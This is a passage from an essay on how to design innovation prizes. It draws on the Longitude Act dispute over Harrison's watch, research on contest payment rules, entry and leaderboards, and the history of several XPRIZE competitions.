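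The watch reached Barbados in May 1764. Gould gives its error as 38.4 seconds over seven weeks, or less than ten miles, a third of what the top tier allowed. Everyone agreed that it had met the accuracy requirement.

There was still reason to worry about the judge, because Maskelyne was also in Barbados to test the rival method of lunar distances. William Harrison objected that he was not impartial, and Maskelyne then asked someone else to make the necessary observations. But Higgitt (2015) notes that Maskelyne became Astronomer Royal on 8 February 1765 and attended the Board as a Commissioner for the first time the next day. The result of the trial was on the agenda at that meeting.

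### The 1765 Act and the Greenwich test

The Board now asked Parliament to split the reward, and a new Act in May 1765 did so. Harrison could receive the first £10,000, including the £2,500 he already had, once he explained how the watch worked and surrendered his four timekeepers. He took H4 apart in front of Maskelyne and six others that August and collected the balance in October.

The second half of the reward depended on copies of the watch. Royal Museums Greenwich says the condition was proof that other makers could produce similar timekeepers, whereas Gould says Harrison himself had to make two more. Harrison complained that the Act specified neither the number of copies nor the trial. The Board took seven months to settle the number and another eleven to propose a trial. The watches would spend ten months under Maskelyne at Greenwich and two on a ship in the Downs, an anchorage off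 Kent. Even then, Harrison said, the Board would not promise to be satisfied if the watches passed.

He also saw that the trial would not answer the Board's question, because if he made the copies himself, they would show only that someone who had already made such a watch could make more.

In the meantime the Board sent H4 to Greenwich, where Maskelyne tested it for ten months from May 1766. It gained nearly 20 seconds a day, or about 14 minutes over six weeks, which is equivalent to 3½° of longitude. Maskelyne concluded that nobody could rely on it to give longitude within one degree on a West Indies voyage, or within half a degree for more than a fortnight. He still thought it a useful invention, especially alongside observations of the Moon.

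Harrison replied that he had altered the rate himself while the watch was in pieces, and that Maskelyne should have measured the new rate first. He took the average gain over six quiet summer weeks, 16.9 seconds a day, and claimed that, with this correction, the watch met the 1714 limit in every six-week period except during severe frost or when Maskelyne had placed it in positions it would never take at sea. He also objected that the watch had sat in a glass-lidded box in a sunny window while the thermometer was in the shade, and that Maskelyne alone controlled the clock used to check it.

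Harrison was right that judging a watch without its rate makes no sense. But his own calculation has a similar weakness, because he chose the rate after seeing the readings and then set aside the results he considered unfair. He also says that Maskelyne compared each later six-week period with the one before it, which would have allowed for a steady gain. The two men had never agreed on what the watch had to do on land, so each could interpret the same readings as a pass or a failure.

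Larcum Kendall, a watchmaker whom the Board had hired to reproduce H4, provided better evidence on whether it could be copied. He finished in 1770, and James Cook, who used the copy on his voyage of 1772–75, called it "our never-failing guide". Harrison and his son completed another watch, H5, in 1770. It erred by only 4½ seconds in ten weeks at King George III's private observatory, but the Board refused to count an unofficial test. With the king's support, Harrison petitioned Parliament, which voted him £8,750 in 1773.

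### Harrison's case and the Board's

Dava Sobel's bestseller *Longitude* (1995) portrays Harrison as a lone genius and Maskelyne as the villain. Historians have since objected to both portraits. Cambridge University Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* points out that the Commissioners worked openly with Harrison for more than two decades before they fell out. These objections do not settle who was right about the reward.

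Oxford University Press' *How John Harrison invented the first portable precision timekeeper* (2020) defends Harrison's claim. Parliament defined success in 1714, and Commissioners encouraged him to work to that definition until the 1750s. Parliament did not ask for watches that others could make in quantity, and might well have rejected that condition as premature when nobody knew whether any method would work. The full reward was less than half the cost of a large warship, so a single successful demonstration would have been good value. Parliament could then have offered more money for cheaper versions, and the Board did later pay other watchmakers to develop them.

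Harrison also argued on legal grounds that Parliament would have had no reason to specify a trial if the Commissioners were free to add whatever trials they liked.

The Board's defenders start from the purpose of the Act. Oxford University Press's 2017 article says the Commissioners still did not know after Barbados whether Harrison could explain his design to other makers, whether moderately competent makers could build it at a reasonable price, and whether the result depended on his exceptional talent. These questions mattered because the navy could not equip its ships if only Harrison could make the timekeeper. The Commissioners were also spending public money, and a mistake would have embarrassed them.

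They had good reasons to doubt that a written description would be enough. Bennett (2014), in *James Short and John Harrison*, shows that several leading astronomers of the period had ground telescope mirrors by hand and knew how much of the skill written accounts left out. Newton had written that people would learn to polish mirrors better by practice than from his description. Harrison was especially bad at explaining his work. When he published his ideas in 1775, a reviewer found them so obscure that he printed passages translated into ordinary English.

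People at the time also may not have seen the Act as a final contract. *Launching the Eighteenth-Century Search for Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes longitude legislation as "revisable and open-ended". This helps explain why the Board thought it could go back to Parliament, but it would have been little comfort to someone who had organised his working life around the original terms.

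Later events partly support the Board. Chronometers, as accurate sea clocks came to be called, were expensive at first, and ships adopted them widely only in the early 1800s, after John Arnold, Thomas Earnshaw and others had simplified them. The two Oxford University Press articles differ on how much those designs owed to H4. The 2017 article describes them as quite different from Harrison's work, while the 2020 article maintains that they relied on several of its essential parts.

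Harrison seems to have the stronger claim to the money, at least from the Barbados result onwards. The Board was right that its aim required copies, but it made them a condition of a reward he had reasonable grounds to think he had already won. It could have paid him and offered a separate sum for the copies. Contests that change their rules midway still run into this problem.

### Lunar distances

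The main rival to the watch used the Moon as a clock. A navigator measured the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star, then used tables to find the Greenwich time at which that angle would occur. The Moon moves against the stars by only about 0.55° an hour, while the Earth turns 15°, so an error in the measured angle causes an error about 27 times larger in the longitude. To meet the half-degree limit, the navigator had to measure the angle to within about a sixtieth of a degree from a moving deck, and the tables had to be at least as accurate. Map Happenings says that the calculation could take up to four hours at the time.

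Harrison argued that the Moon was too close to the Sun to use for six days a month, and that on another 13 the navigator would need to observe a star and the horizon in the dark, which he thought impracticable. This left 11 usable days, if the weather was clear. Harrison stood to gain from the comparison, but these limits were real, and a watch does not have the same gaps.

The lunar method nevertheless earned rewards. The Board paid £3,000 to the widow of Tobias Mayer, the German mathematician whose lunar tables the method used. From 1766 Maskelyne published the Nautical Almanac, which contained much of the calculation already done. Harrison complained that the public had spent at least £6,600 on the method without a proper trial. Maskelyne had in fact tested it on a voyage to St Helena in 1761, though not on the West Indies voyage that Harrison had to complete.

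Some difference in treatment was reasonable. Any printer can copy a table, so the Board had less reason to worry about reproducing Mayer's work than Harrison's. The doubt about lunar distances was whether ordinary officers could take the measurements and do the sums. In 1714 Parliament could have described what a ship's officer should be able to do, with what training and at what cost, and applied that description to both methods. It could hardly have listed their weak points, since the methods did not yet exist.

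### The Longitude Prize of 2014

A new £10 million Longitude Prize, for work on antibiotic resistance, marked the Act's 300th anniversary. Bacteria become resistant more quickly when people take antibiotics that they do not need or that do not work on their infection. The organisers asked for an accurate, affordable, quick and easy-to-use test that would help health workers anywhere in the world give the right antibiotic at the right time. These requirements specify much of what "practicable and useful" left undefined in 1714.

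In June 2024 the Swedish company Sysmex Astrego won £8 million for its PA-100 AST System. A health worker loads a urine sample into a cartridge, and the machine detects bacteria and measures how they grow in different antibiotics. It can show within about 15 minutes whether the patient has a bacterial infection, and within about 45 minutes which of those antibiotics should work. Laboratory testing usually takes two or three days.

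The test is a real advance for urinary infections, which are among the most common reasons for prescribing antibiotics. It does not apply to coughs, sore throats or the antibiotics that farmers give to animals. Even for urinary infections, it can slow resistance only if clinics buy the machines and doctors act on the results. The winner's £8 million did not depend on how many patients the test reached.

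The criterion therefore described a useful test quite fully but left open how much of the problem the test had to address. This was probably sensible, because a prize for a test that covered every common infection might have gone unclaimed, as the Rockefeller Foundation's did. A sponsor who makes that choice should still say publicly which infections count and what share of unnecessary prescriptions they account for. Otherwise people may mistake a solution to part of the problem for a solution to the whole.

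### Turning "useful" into something a judge can decide

Removing the word "useful" from the 1714 Act would have made the criterion easier to judge but worse. A clock could have met the distance requirement even if it worked only once, cost as much as a ship, and could not be made by anyone else after its maker died. Parliament needed the word, but it also needed to say what would count as evidence of usefulness.

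In 1767, Harrison argued that anyone who doubted his invention's "general practicability" must believe one of three things: that a timekeeper cannot find longitude well enough, that other workmen could not make one from the information he had given, or that it would cost too much. He answered each objection. For the second, he cited Thomas Mudge, a watchmaker who had seen H4 dismantled and told the Commons that he could make such watches equally well. For the third, he predicted that a timekeeper would cost about £100 within a few years, and perhaps £70 or £80 with simpler machinery.

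Each of those doubts suggests a test. The table shows how someone drafting the rules after H4's first voyage might have written these tests. The numbers are illustrative.

| Doubt about the watch | Condition that a judge can check |
|---|---|
| It was lucky | It passes on two voyages, with its rate in a sealed letter before each |
| Only the inventor can make it | Two makers who do not work for the inventor each build one from the written description, and both pass |
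| It costs too much | One of those makers signs a contract to supply 20 at no more than £100 each |
| Only an expert can use it | The ship's own officers take the readings, after a day's instruction |
| It fails in bad conditions | It passes across a stated range of temperatures and positions, which the judges measure beside the watch |

The sponsor should pay separately for each of these conditions. An inventor can control whether a watch keeps time but has much less control over whether a stranger builds a good copy, so the sponsor should pay a large part of the reward after the first demonstration. It should also pay for the copies, as the Board did with Kendall, but on stronger terms. According to Harrison, the Board paid Kendall in advance and did not require him to guarantee that his watch would run. A better contract would have held back part of the fee until the copy passed. Rewarding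 actual adoption requires a different payment rule.

Parliament eventually moved towards this approach. In 1774 it repealed the earlier Acts, halved the top reward to £10,000 and set out the trials for timekeepers in great detail, according to a bookseller's description on AbeBooks. The arguments continued despite the precise rules, and Mudge later objected to the Board's trial method for chronometers.

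Judges will always have some discretion, because a sponsor cannot foresee every way an entry might disappoint. The rules can limit that discretion by listing the questions judges may raise and setting a deadline for adding more. Judges should give the entrant their calculations along with their decision, and anyone with a stake in a rival method should give evidence but not vote. If the judges raise a new doubt after an entry has passed, the sponsor should still pay what it promised and fund the extra test itself.

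## Choosing how the target pays

Harrison's watch was more than three times as accurate at Barbados as the top longitude reward required, but the extra accuracy earned him nothing. Paying this way works if the sponsor only needs navigators to know their position to within 30 miles. A sponsor who wants the best watch anyone can make, or a watch on every ship, has to pay in a different way.

### What one more tonne is worth

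Suppose a port wants a machine that clears floating plastic, and its criterion is the number of tonnes a machine collects in a month's trial. If s is an entrant's result, the three payment rules are:

- Threshold rule: payment = P if s ≥ T, otherwise 0
- Ranking rule: payment = P if s is higher than every rival's result, otherwise 0
- Per-unit rule: payment = r × s

Suppose the prize P is $1 million, the threshold T is 90 tonnes and the rate r is $10,000 per tonne.

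Under the ranking rule, an extra tonne matters only if it moves the entrant past the best rival, so its value is P multiplied by the chance that this rival finishes between the entrant's old result and the new one. If the best rival is equally likely to finish anywhere from 90 to 100 tonnes, each extra tonne in that range raises the entrant's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The table shows what one more tonne is worth.

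| Entrant's result now | Threshold of 90 | Ranking, best rival at 90–100 | Ranking, best rival below 80 | Per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 tonnes | $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 89 tonnes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 95 tonnes | $0 | $100,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Each rule gives entrants a reason to stop at a different point. Under the threshold rule, they should stop at 90 tonnes, although an AI agent given the same target may not stop there as a person who has already been paid would. Under the ranking rule, they should stop when they are safely ahead or hopelessly behind. Under the per-unit rule, they should stop when the next tonne costs more than $10,000 to collect, which is where the port would want them to stop if a tonne is worth $10,000 to it.

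These figures assume a perfect test. Suppose instead that a machine's result varies by chance from month to month, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of four tonnes. A machine that averages 95 tonnes would pass 89% of the time, and one that averages 96 would pass 93% of the time. The extra tonne is now worth about $39,000, so entrants have a reason to aim above the threshold. But about one in ten machines that average 85 tonnes would also pass.

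A sponsor can give entrants more reasons to continue by splitting the reward into tiers, as Parliament did with its three longitude rewards. Rosen (1985), in *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, similarly argues that players who reach the late rounds of a knockout contest tend to slack off unless the top prizes are large enough to make the remaining rounds worth the effort.

### First to finish or best by a date

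The sponsor also has to decide what ends the contest. It can award the prize to the first entrant to meet a fixed objective, whenever that happens, or to the best entry at a fixed deadline.

With a fixed objective, the sponsor must set a numerical threshold before anyone knows what is possible. If the deadline is fixed instead, the criterion only has to rank the entries, so the port would not need to know whether 90 tonnes was realistic. But the test must distinguish the leading entries, which may be very close, as they were in the Netflix contest.

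A deadline also makes it easier to trust the sponsor. *Digging for Golden Carrots* (Taylor 1995) addresses the problem that a sponsor often cannot observe researchers' effort and a court cannot verify the quality of their results. A sponsor that has promised a set sum for the best entry at the deadline must pay somebody, so it saves nothing by disparaging the entries. The Board of Longitude, in contrast, kept public money for as long as it could find fault with Harrison's watch.

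Either kind of contest can end without a useful result. A fixed objective may be impossible, or too expensive to reach for the prize offered, so that no one wins and the offer stays open. If the objective is too easy, the sponsor pays for something barely adequate and the winner has no reason to improve it. A deadline almost guarantees a winner, but the best entry may be useless, and a better approach that needed another year gets nothing. Sponsors usually address this by setting a minimum standard and keeping the money if no entry meets it, much as the Royal Agricultural Society's judges could withhold a medal. A minimum standard brings back some of the difficulty of choosing a number and some of the sponsor's temptation not to pay.

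Entrants may also give up on an achievable fixed target because other teams' failures make it look impossible. Suppose every team starts out thinking a problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and that if it is, each team has a 20% chance of solving it each year. After three years, a team that knows only about its own failures should put the chance that the problem is solvable at 34%. If it knows that three other teams have also failed for three years, it should put the chance at 6%, and it will probably give up.

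*Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, models a contest of this kind. In the model, news of a rival's progress shows that the goal is feasible but may discourage teams that are behind. Bimpikis et al. find that intermediate awards can help the sponsor release this information in a useful way.

Another solution is to keep successes secret. Work by Marina Halac, Navin Kartik and Qingmin Liu, described by Columbia Business School, compares announcing a success at once with hiding it until a deadline. It also compares paying only the first successful team with dividing the prize among all that succeed. In their model, hiding successes and sharing the prize equally works best under certain conditions. A team that has failed so far does not learn that everyone else has failed too, and it can still earn a share if it succeeds after another team. However, teams may keep working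 on a problem that a rival has already solved.

### One prize or ten

A ranking rule can pay the winner alone or several of the best entrants. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, compared the two in a contest they ran in Mexico with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher. Entrants had 54 hours to develop software that would help small clinics and laboratories get access to high-quality medical equipment. The 184 people who signed up entered as 39 teams and 93 individuals. The researchers randomly assigned these entrants to two separate competitions, each with $15,000 in prizes. In one, the best entry won the full amount. In the other, the top four won $6,000, $3,000, $1,500 and $900, and the next six won $600 each.

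These amounts show why a single prize might encourage risk. An entrant might have to choose between a safe design that will come fifth and an unusual one that has a one-in-ten chance of coming first and will otherwise win nothing. With ten prizes, either design wins $600 on average. With one prize, the safe design wins nothing and the unusual one wins an average of $1,500.

Of those competing for the single prize, 33% submitted something, against 30% in the other group, so there was no sign that the single prize had put people off. Six industry experts judged the entries and ranked those from the single-prize group almost 25% higher for novelty, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. They also ranked them about 15% higher overall, but this could easily have been chance, and the entries did no better on any of the other four qualities they scored. Most people in both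 groups, including the person who won the $15,000, said they would have preferred several prizes.

The result is useful but fragile, because only about 42 entries reached the judges. If the single prize worked by encouraging risk, we might expect people who like taking risks to do especially well under it, but Graff Zivin and Lyons found no evidence that they did.

The answer seems to be different for routine work. Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, had people solve mazes. Participants solved the most when there were several prizes of different sizes, fewer when there was a single large prize, and the fewest when payment did not depend on performance. A maze requires effort more than a new idea, and graded prizes give people in the middle of the field something to work for. Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022), in a review for the think tank Rethink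 Priorities, conclude that a single prize is probably better. That seems right for a sponsor looking for novelty, but too general for every contest.

### How many entrants to admit

Taylor argues against letting everyone enter. When more researchers compete, each is less likely to win and will spend less on trying. If two equally good entrants compete for a $1 million prize, neither should spend more than $500,000, and with 20 entrants the limit falls to $50,000 each. In some later models, the ideal number of entrants is two.

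But a sponsor usually wants only the best entry, and more entrants mean more chances of an exceptional one. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten entries is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above it. Suppose doubling the field from ten to 20 discourages everyone and lowers all scores by five points. If the standard deviation is three points, the larger field adds only one point to the best score, for a net loss of four. If it is 30 points, the larger field adds ten, for a net gain of five. Open entry should therefore help most when nobody knows which approach will work and the results vary widely.

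In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011), Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani tested this on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software. In its regular contests, hundreds of people had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. TopCoder divided them into "rooms" of up to 20, and each person competed mainly against the others in the room. Some people signed up but did not appear, so the number of rivals varied largely by chance. Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms working on the same problem, adjusting for differences in skill. They counted each room's attempt at each problem as a separate contest, which gave them 9,661 contests covering 645 problems.

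TopCoder's staff had labelled each problem by the areas of knowledge it needed. Problems that needed only one usually had a standard solution. In one of these, entrants had to work out how many overlapping playing cards it takes to reach a given distance past the edge of a table, and 82% of submissions were correct. A problem about basketball strategy combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it submitted a working solution. The table shows how scores changed with each additional rival.

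| Type of problem | Average score | Best score in the room |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | Down 4.6 points | No detectable change |
| One area of knowledge | Down 8.1 points | Down 5.5 points |
| Several areas | Down 2.3 points | Up 2.2 points |

These changes are small, especially the gain of 2.2 points, given an average score of 283 points and an average winning score of 314. Still, the difference between the two types of problem fits the bell-curve example. The results support Taylor's premise that people do less when they have more rivals. They support his conclusion, that sponsors should limit entry, only for familiar problems.

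Nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the study is little help in choosing between two entrants and 20, or between 20 and 1,000. Effort fell just as much in contests that offered no cash, so dilution of the prize money doesn't fully explain the fall.

More rivals may also affect the best entrants differently from the rest. In *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied 2,775 people in 755 software contests that assigned entrants at random. Most did worse when they had more rivals, but the most skilled did better. This further weakens the case for limiting entry, since the most skilled are the most likely to win.

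TopCoder's rooms are a compromise, because anyone can enter but nobody has to beat hundreds of people to win something. A sponsor who admits many entrants needs a more accurate test, because luck inflates the winning score more when there are more entrants. If 20 entries are equally good and the test has a random error of two points, the winning score will overstate the winner's quality by nearly four points on average.

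### What close rivals do to originality

Even with the right number of entrants, an entrant who is well ahead may stop trying new ideas. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) found this in 122 online logo design contests. A typical contest offered about $250 to a single winner and attracted 33 designers, who could enter as many designs as they liked. Sponsors rated designs from one to five stars during the contest. Designers could see how many top ratings there were, but not which rival designs had received them. Gross measured originality with software that compared each new logo with the designer's earlier ones.

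After a first five-star rating, designers with no five-star rival typically entered a near copy of the successful logo. Having a five-star rival roughly halved this effect. Designers with a five-star logo were most likely to try something original when they had exactly one five-star rival, and 52% did so. When they had three or more, nearly 70% gave up.

Gross explains this with a model in which a designer's chance of winning is the total quality of the designer's entries divided by the total quality of all entries. Suppose the first logo has a quality of 1. A variation on it adds 1, while an original design has a 40% chance of adding 3 and a 60% chance of adding 1/3. The table shows how much each option adds to the designer's expected winnings from a $250 prize.

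| Total quality of rivals' designs | Another variation | An original design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $33 | $31 |
| 4 | $33 | $38 |
| 100 | $2 | $3 |

A designer who is far ahead gains little from a brilliant new logo, so a variation on an earlier design is the better choice. A new design is worth more when rivals are closer, but neither is worth the effort when the field is very strong.

The model assumes that original designs are risky but better on average. To check this, Gross hired professional designers to rescore the 316 five-star logos on a finer scale. They gave the original logos higher scores on average but disagreed more about them, which fits the assumption. Logos are much simpler than most research, and the winner depends on the sponsor's taste, so the figure of one close rival may not hold in other contests. But a runaway leader and a crowded field are probably both bad for originality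 in those contests too.

### Whether to show the scores

Entrants can react to their rivals only if they know how those rivals are doing. A live leaderboard may motivate those close behind and lead others to quit. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied the overall effect in contests on Kaggle, a data prediction website. They used records from 57 contests, with an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000, to model when entrants continue and when they stop. They then used the model to estimate what would have happened without the leaderboard.

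According to the model, the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7% on average, mainly because it kept the stronger entrants working longer. But it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests. The leaderboard encouraged more submissions in contests where each one was expensive relative to the prize and where the strong entrants' scores varied widely, so that the lead often changed.

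Since these estimates depend on the model, Lemus and Marshall also ran an experiment. They divided 220 students into 44 contests of five people, each lasting ten days with a $50 gift card for the winner. Half of the contests showed a leaderboard. The contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions each, compared with about eight in the others, and had higher best scores.

Both results favour showing the scores, but the students' task was to fill in the missing values of a mathematical function, where a better score is a good sign of getting closer to the solution. Neither result addresses Lehman and Stanley's warning about problems where scores must get worse before they can improve. A public score also helps entrants fit their methods to the test. More submissions also add to entrants' costs, and Lemus and Marshall estimate that in most of the Kaggle contests the entrants' combined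 costs exceeded the prize.

*Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) finds that, in its model, a sponsor gets the most effort by giving no feedback in an early phase and then announcing every success immediately. The sponsor can also pay for progress during the contest, as Netflix did. *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests* (Lemus and Marshall, 2025) reports, from a separate model and experiment, that such prizes can significantly improve the results.

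### Matching the rule to the aim

Evidence from contests lasting hours or weeks may not apply to research that takes years, so the choices in this table are starting points.

| Aim | Payment rule | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Show that something can be done | Threshold, first to reach it | Intermediate prizes, in case entrants lose hope |
| Reach a known level, with no use for more | Threshold | An allowance for errors in the test |
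| Get the best result possible by a certain date | Ranking | A minimum standard and a test that can separate the leaders |
| Find a new approach to an unfamiliar problem | Ranking, with one large prize | Open entry, in separate groups if there are many entrants |
| Improve on a standard solution | Ranking, among a few well-matched entrants | A live leaderboard, with hidden data for the final result |
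| Get a lot of routine work done | Ranking with graded prizes, or per unit | Checks on quality |
| Get a finished product widely used | Per unit | A minimum specification and a cap on the total |

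## Asking for a demonstrated feat: the XPRIZE competitions

The XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit founded in 1994, became known for threshold prizes for feats that anyone could watch, such as flying to space and back. Kay (2011), in *Managing Innovation Prizes in Government*, drew on interviews with prize managers and advised sponsors to choose targets of this kind, so that the public can see when somebody has succeeded. The foundation usually also hoped that an industry would follow, but a single success is fairly weak evidence that one will.

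### Two flights to the edge of space

In May 1996 the foundation offered $10 million to the first non-governmental team to fly a reusable crewed craft to 100 km twice within two weeks. The organisers of the prize, later named the Ansari XPRIZE, wanted to show that private space flight was feasible, change public opinion of what private industry could do, and create business opportunities.

The organisers wrote some of their aims into the rules indirectly. Because they had tourism in mind, the craft had to carry a pilot and have room for two passengers, or carry the passengers' equivalent weight. The two-week limit was a rough test of running costs, since a ship that needed weeks of rebuilding after each trip would be expensive to fly. For the same reason, teams could replace no more than 10% of the craft's weight, excluding fuel, between flights. At least 90% of a team's money had to come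 from private sources.

The criterion specified a height but not a speed, so a craft could win without being nearly powerful enough to reach orbit. Lifting one kilogram to 100 km takes about 1 megajoule of energy. A craft in low orbit also travels at about 7.8 km a second, and reaching that speed takes another 30 megajoules per kilogram.

Scaled Composites, a Californian aircraft company backed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, won the prize with flights on 29 September and 4 October 2004. Its craft, SpaceShipOne, had a wing that pivoted upwards to slow it on the way down. Each flight carried a pilot and no passengers.

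A speaker quoted in Scientific American put the teams' total spending at a little over $60 million, less than the $100 million that supporters of prizes often cite. Scaled Composites alone spent about $30 million. Kay found that only three of the 26 teams made any kind of test flight and only the winner attempted the feat, so total spending is a poor measure of how much useful work the prize paid for.

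There is better evidence that the prize drew in new people. More than half of the teams formed only after the announcement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review (2013), although the same commercial opportunities had already existed. The organisers had deliberately chosen a purse too small to interest traditional aerospace companies.

Passenger service took far longer to achieve than the prize. Virgin Galactic signed a $250 million contract with Scaled Composites for a fleet of larger craft and hoped to fly customers by 2007. That year, an explosion during a ground test killed three Scaled employees, and a co-pilot died in a test flight in 2014. Commercial flights began in June 2023, almost 19 years after the win, and ran roughly monthly for a year before the company retired its only working ship to build new ones. That ship typically peaked below 90 km, which would have been too low to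 win the prize.

This delay doesn't make the prize a failure, because the organisers had also wanted to change opinions, and the win attracted a serious customer. But teams could win without doing what Virgin Galactic found hardest, making a larger version safe enough for paying passengers.

### A broad rule and a narrow one

Kay compares the Ansari prize with the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge, which the foundation ran for NASA from 2006 to 2009. The challenge offered $2 million in total for small rocket craft that could take off vertically, hover, land on a pad some distance away, and then fly back. The easier level required 90 seconds in the air each way, while the harder one required 180 seconds and a landing on a surface built to resemble the Moon's.

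Twelve small American teams competed over the four years. Nobody won in 2006, when the teams had only about four months to prepare, or in 2007, so the prize money rolled over. By the end, Masten Space Systems had won $1.15 million and Armadillo Aerospace the other $850,000. NASA then paid the two companies $475,000 for further test flights.

In a companion study that Challenge Works summarises, Kay concludes that a prize is more likely to produce something new when its rules are open-ended and the gap in the technology is large. The Ansari rules left the design almost entirely open, and teams tried very different ways of reaching space. The lander rules described a particular NASA need, and teams mostly improved and recombined existing parts. In one comparison that Kay cites, this work cost a third as much as similar technology from a government programme in the 1990s.

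The lander challenge, the narrower prize, may still have had the larger effect on whether anyone did the work. Kay found that it started work in an area where nobody was active, whereas the Ansari prize sped up research that was already under way. There were only two contests, and they also differed in purse, length and difficulty, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in effect came from the wording of the rules. A sponsor can reasonably conclude that a detailed specification suits a buyer who knows what it needs, and that it will probably lead to fewer surprises.

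The lander challenge also shows that judges keep some discretion even when the criterion is precise. In 2009 Armadillo completed the harder level first, but the contest ranked successful teams by how accurately they landed. After Masten failed during its scheduled attempts, the judges allowed it an extra day, and it landed more accurately than Armadillo and won the $1 million first prize. Armadillo's founder, John Carmack, objected that the decision had cost his team $500,000. The argument was entirely about how many attempts a team should get, since everyone could see where the rockets had landed.

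### No landing before the deadline

The foundation's next space prize, the Google Lunar XPRIZE, was much harder to win. Announced in 2007 with a total purse of $30 million, it required a privately funded craft to land on the Moon, travel 500 metres and send back high-definition video. The first team to succeed would receive $20 million. The organisers hoped to make private missions to the Moon affordable, much as they had hoped to start a market in suborbital flight.

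Under the original terms, the first prize would fall to $15 million after 2012 and the offer would close at the end of 2014. The foundation moved the closing date several times, finally to 31 March 2018. In January 2018 it announced that none of the five remaining teams would launch in time, and the main prize expired.

Scientific American reported that Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, warned Congress in 2004 that prizes have to be very large if their objectives are risky and expensive. Some of the experts Kay consulted suggest a purse of a quarter to a third of the expected cost. SpaceIL, an Israeli team that got further than most, spent about $100 million on its mission, so the first prize would have covered a fifth of its costs, whereas Scaled Composites had recovered a third.

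That gap does not seem large enough to explain the result by itself. It probably mattered more that Scaled Composites had a customer waiting, while nobody was buying deliveries to the Moon for most of the contest. Teams had to raise nearly all the money they needed before they could win any prize money, and the financial crisis began soon after the announcement. Kay notes that entrants sometimes find fundraising as hard as the engineering.

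Several teams carried on without the prize:

- SpaceIL's lander crashed on the Moon in April 2019. The foundation gave the team $1 million anyway.
- The Japanese company ispace, which had run Team Hakuto, lost landers in 2023 and 2025.
- Astrobotic, which had left the contest in 2016, launched a lander for NASA in January 2024, but a propellant leak ended the mission before it could try to land.

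In February 2024, Intuitive Machines became the first private company to land a craft softly on the Moon. The company had never entered the contest, and NASA was paying it to carry instruments. NASA had offered a similar contract, worth about $76 million, to Masten, the lander challenge winner. Masten went bankrupt in 2022, and Astrobotic bought its remaining assets.

So the target was achievable, but reaching it took six more years and a government customer with far more money. The prize helped create companies that could bid for the government's contracts. It also paid five teams a total of $5.25 million in 2015 for testing landing systems, rovers and cameras on the ground. Without these milestone prizes, the teams would have won nothing for years of fairly good engineering, because the main prize paid only if a team met the target.

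### When the market gets there first

The Archon Genomics XPRIZE had the opposite problem. When the foundation announced it in 2006, sequencing a person's complete DNA, or genome, cost about $10 million. The foundation offered $10 million to a team that could sequence 100 genomes in ten days for no more than $10,000 each.

Sequencing costs fell so quickly that the foundation rewrote the criterion in 2011. Teams would now have 30 days to sequence the genomes of 100 people aged 100 or more, at no more than $1,000 each. They could make no more than one error per million DNA letters, a tenth of the original limit of one in 100,000. A genome has about three billion letters, so the new limit allowed roughly 3,000 errors in each.

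The foundation cancelled the contest in August 2013, weeks before it was due to start, with only two teams registered. Peter Diamandis, the foundation's founder, said that companies could already sequence a genome in a few days for less than $5,000, and that the prize was no longer driving the improvement.

The market had not met the target, because sequencing a genome still cost more than $1,000 and nobody had shown the required accuracy on 100 genomes under independent test. Customers were paying for cheap, fast sequencing without a prize, but they found it much harder to check accuracy, which matters a great deal to a doctor looking for one harmful mutation. The foundation might have done better to drop the cost and speed requirements and pay for accuracy alone. Cancelling was still better than spending $10 million on progress that was coming anyway, and it let down few people because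 only two teams had registered.

### Changing the rules midway

Another of the foundation's contests, the Progressive Automotive XPRIZE, had a purse of $10 million. On its website in 2009, the foundation gave the goal as "viable, clean and super-efficient cars that people want to buy". The main criterion was a fuel economy of 100 miles per gallon equivalent (MPGe). The foundation changed the contest's rules after more than 100 teams had already committed to it.

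MPGe lets judges compare cars that run on different kinds of energy. A US gallon of petrol contains about 33.7 kilowatt-hours, so an electric car that travels 100 miles on that much electricity scores 100 MPGe. The measure does not count energy lost at the power station. If the station turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, a 100 MPGe electric car needs about as much fuel energy as a petrol car that does 40 miles to the gallon. The organisers therefore also limited greenhouse gas emissions, including those from producing the fuel or electricity.

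No single person knew enough to write all the rules. Burstein and Murray describe in *Governing Innovation Prizes* (2014) how the organisers worked them out over many rounds with automotive engineers, environmental scientists and safety experts. In a small field, the experts who can advise on a target may well be the ones who want to compete for it.

The entries were still a surprise. MIT News' *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) counts 111 teams with 136 vehicles. The teams ranged from Tata Motors to a Philadelphia high school. Campbell's *Incentive competitions as a policy tool for technological innovation* found that 35% of them had not existed before the prize. The vehicles included four-seat cars, three-wheelers and an enclosed motorcycle with small extra wheels to keep it upright at low speed.

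The contest began with one class and one race. Under those rules, a very light two-seater could have beaten every family car, and the sponsor would have learned almost nothing about the cars most people drive. So the organisers split the contest into two divisions and added two more races. MIT News reports that the study's leader, Fiona Murray, considers such changes almost inevitable.

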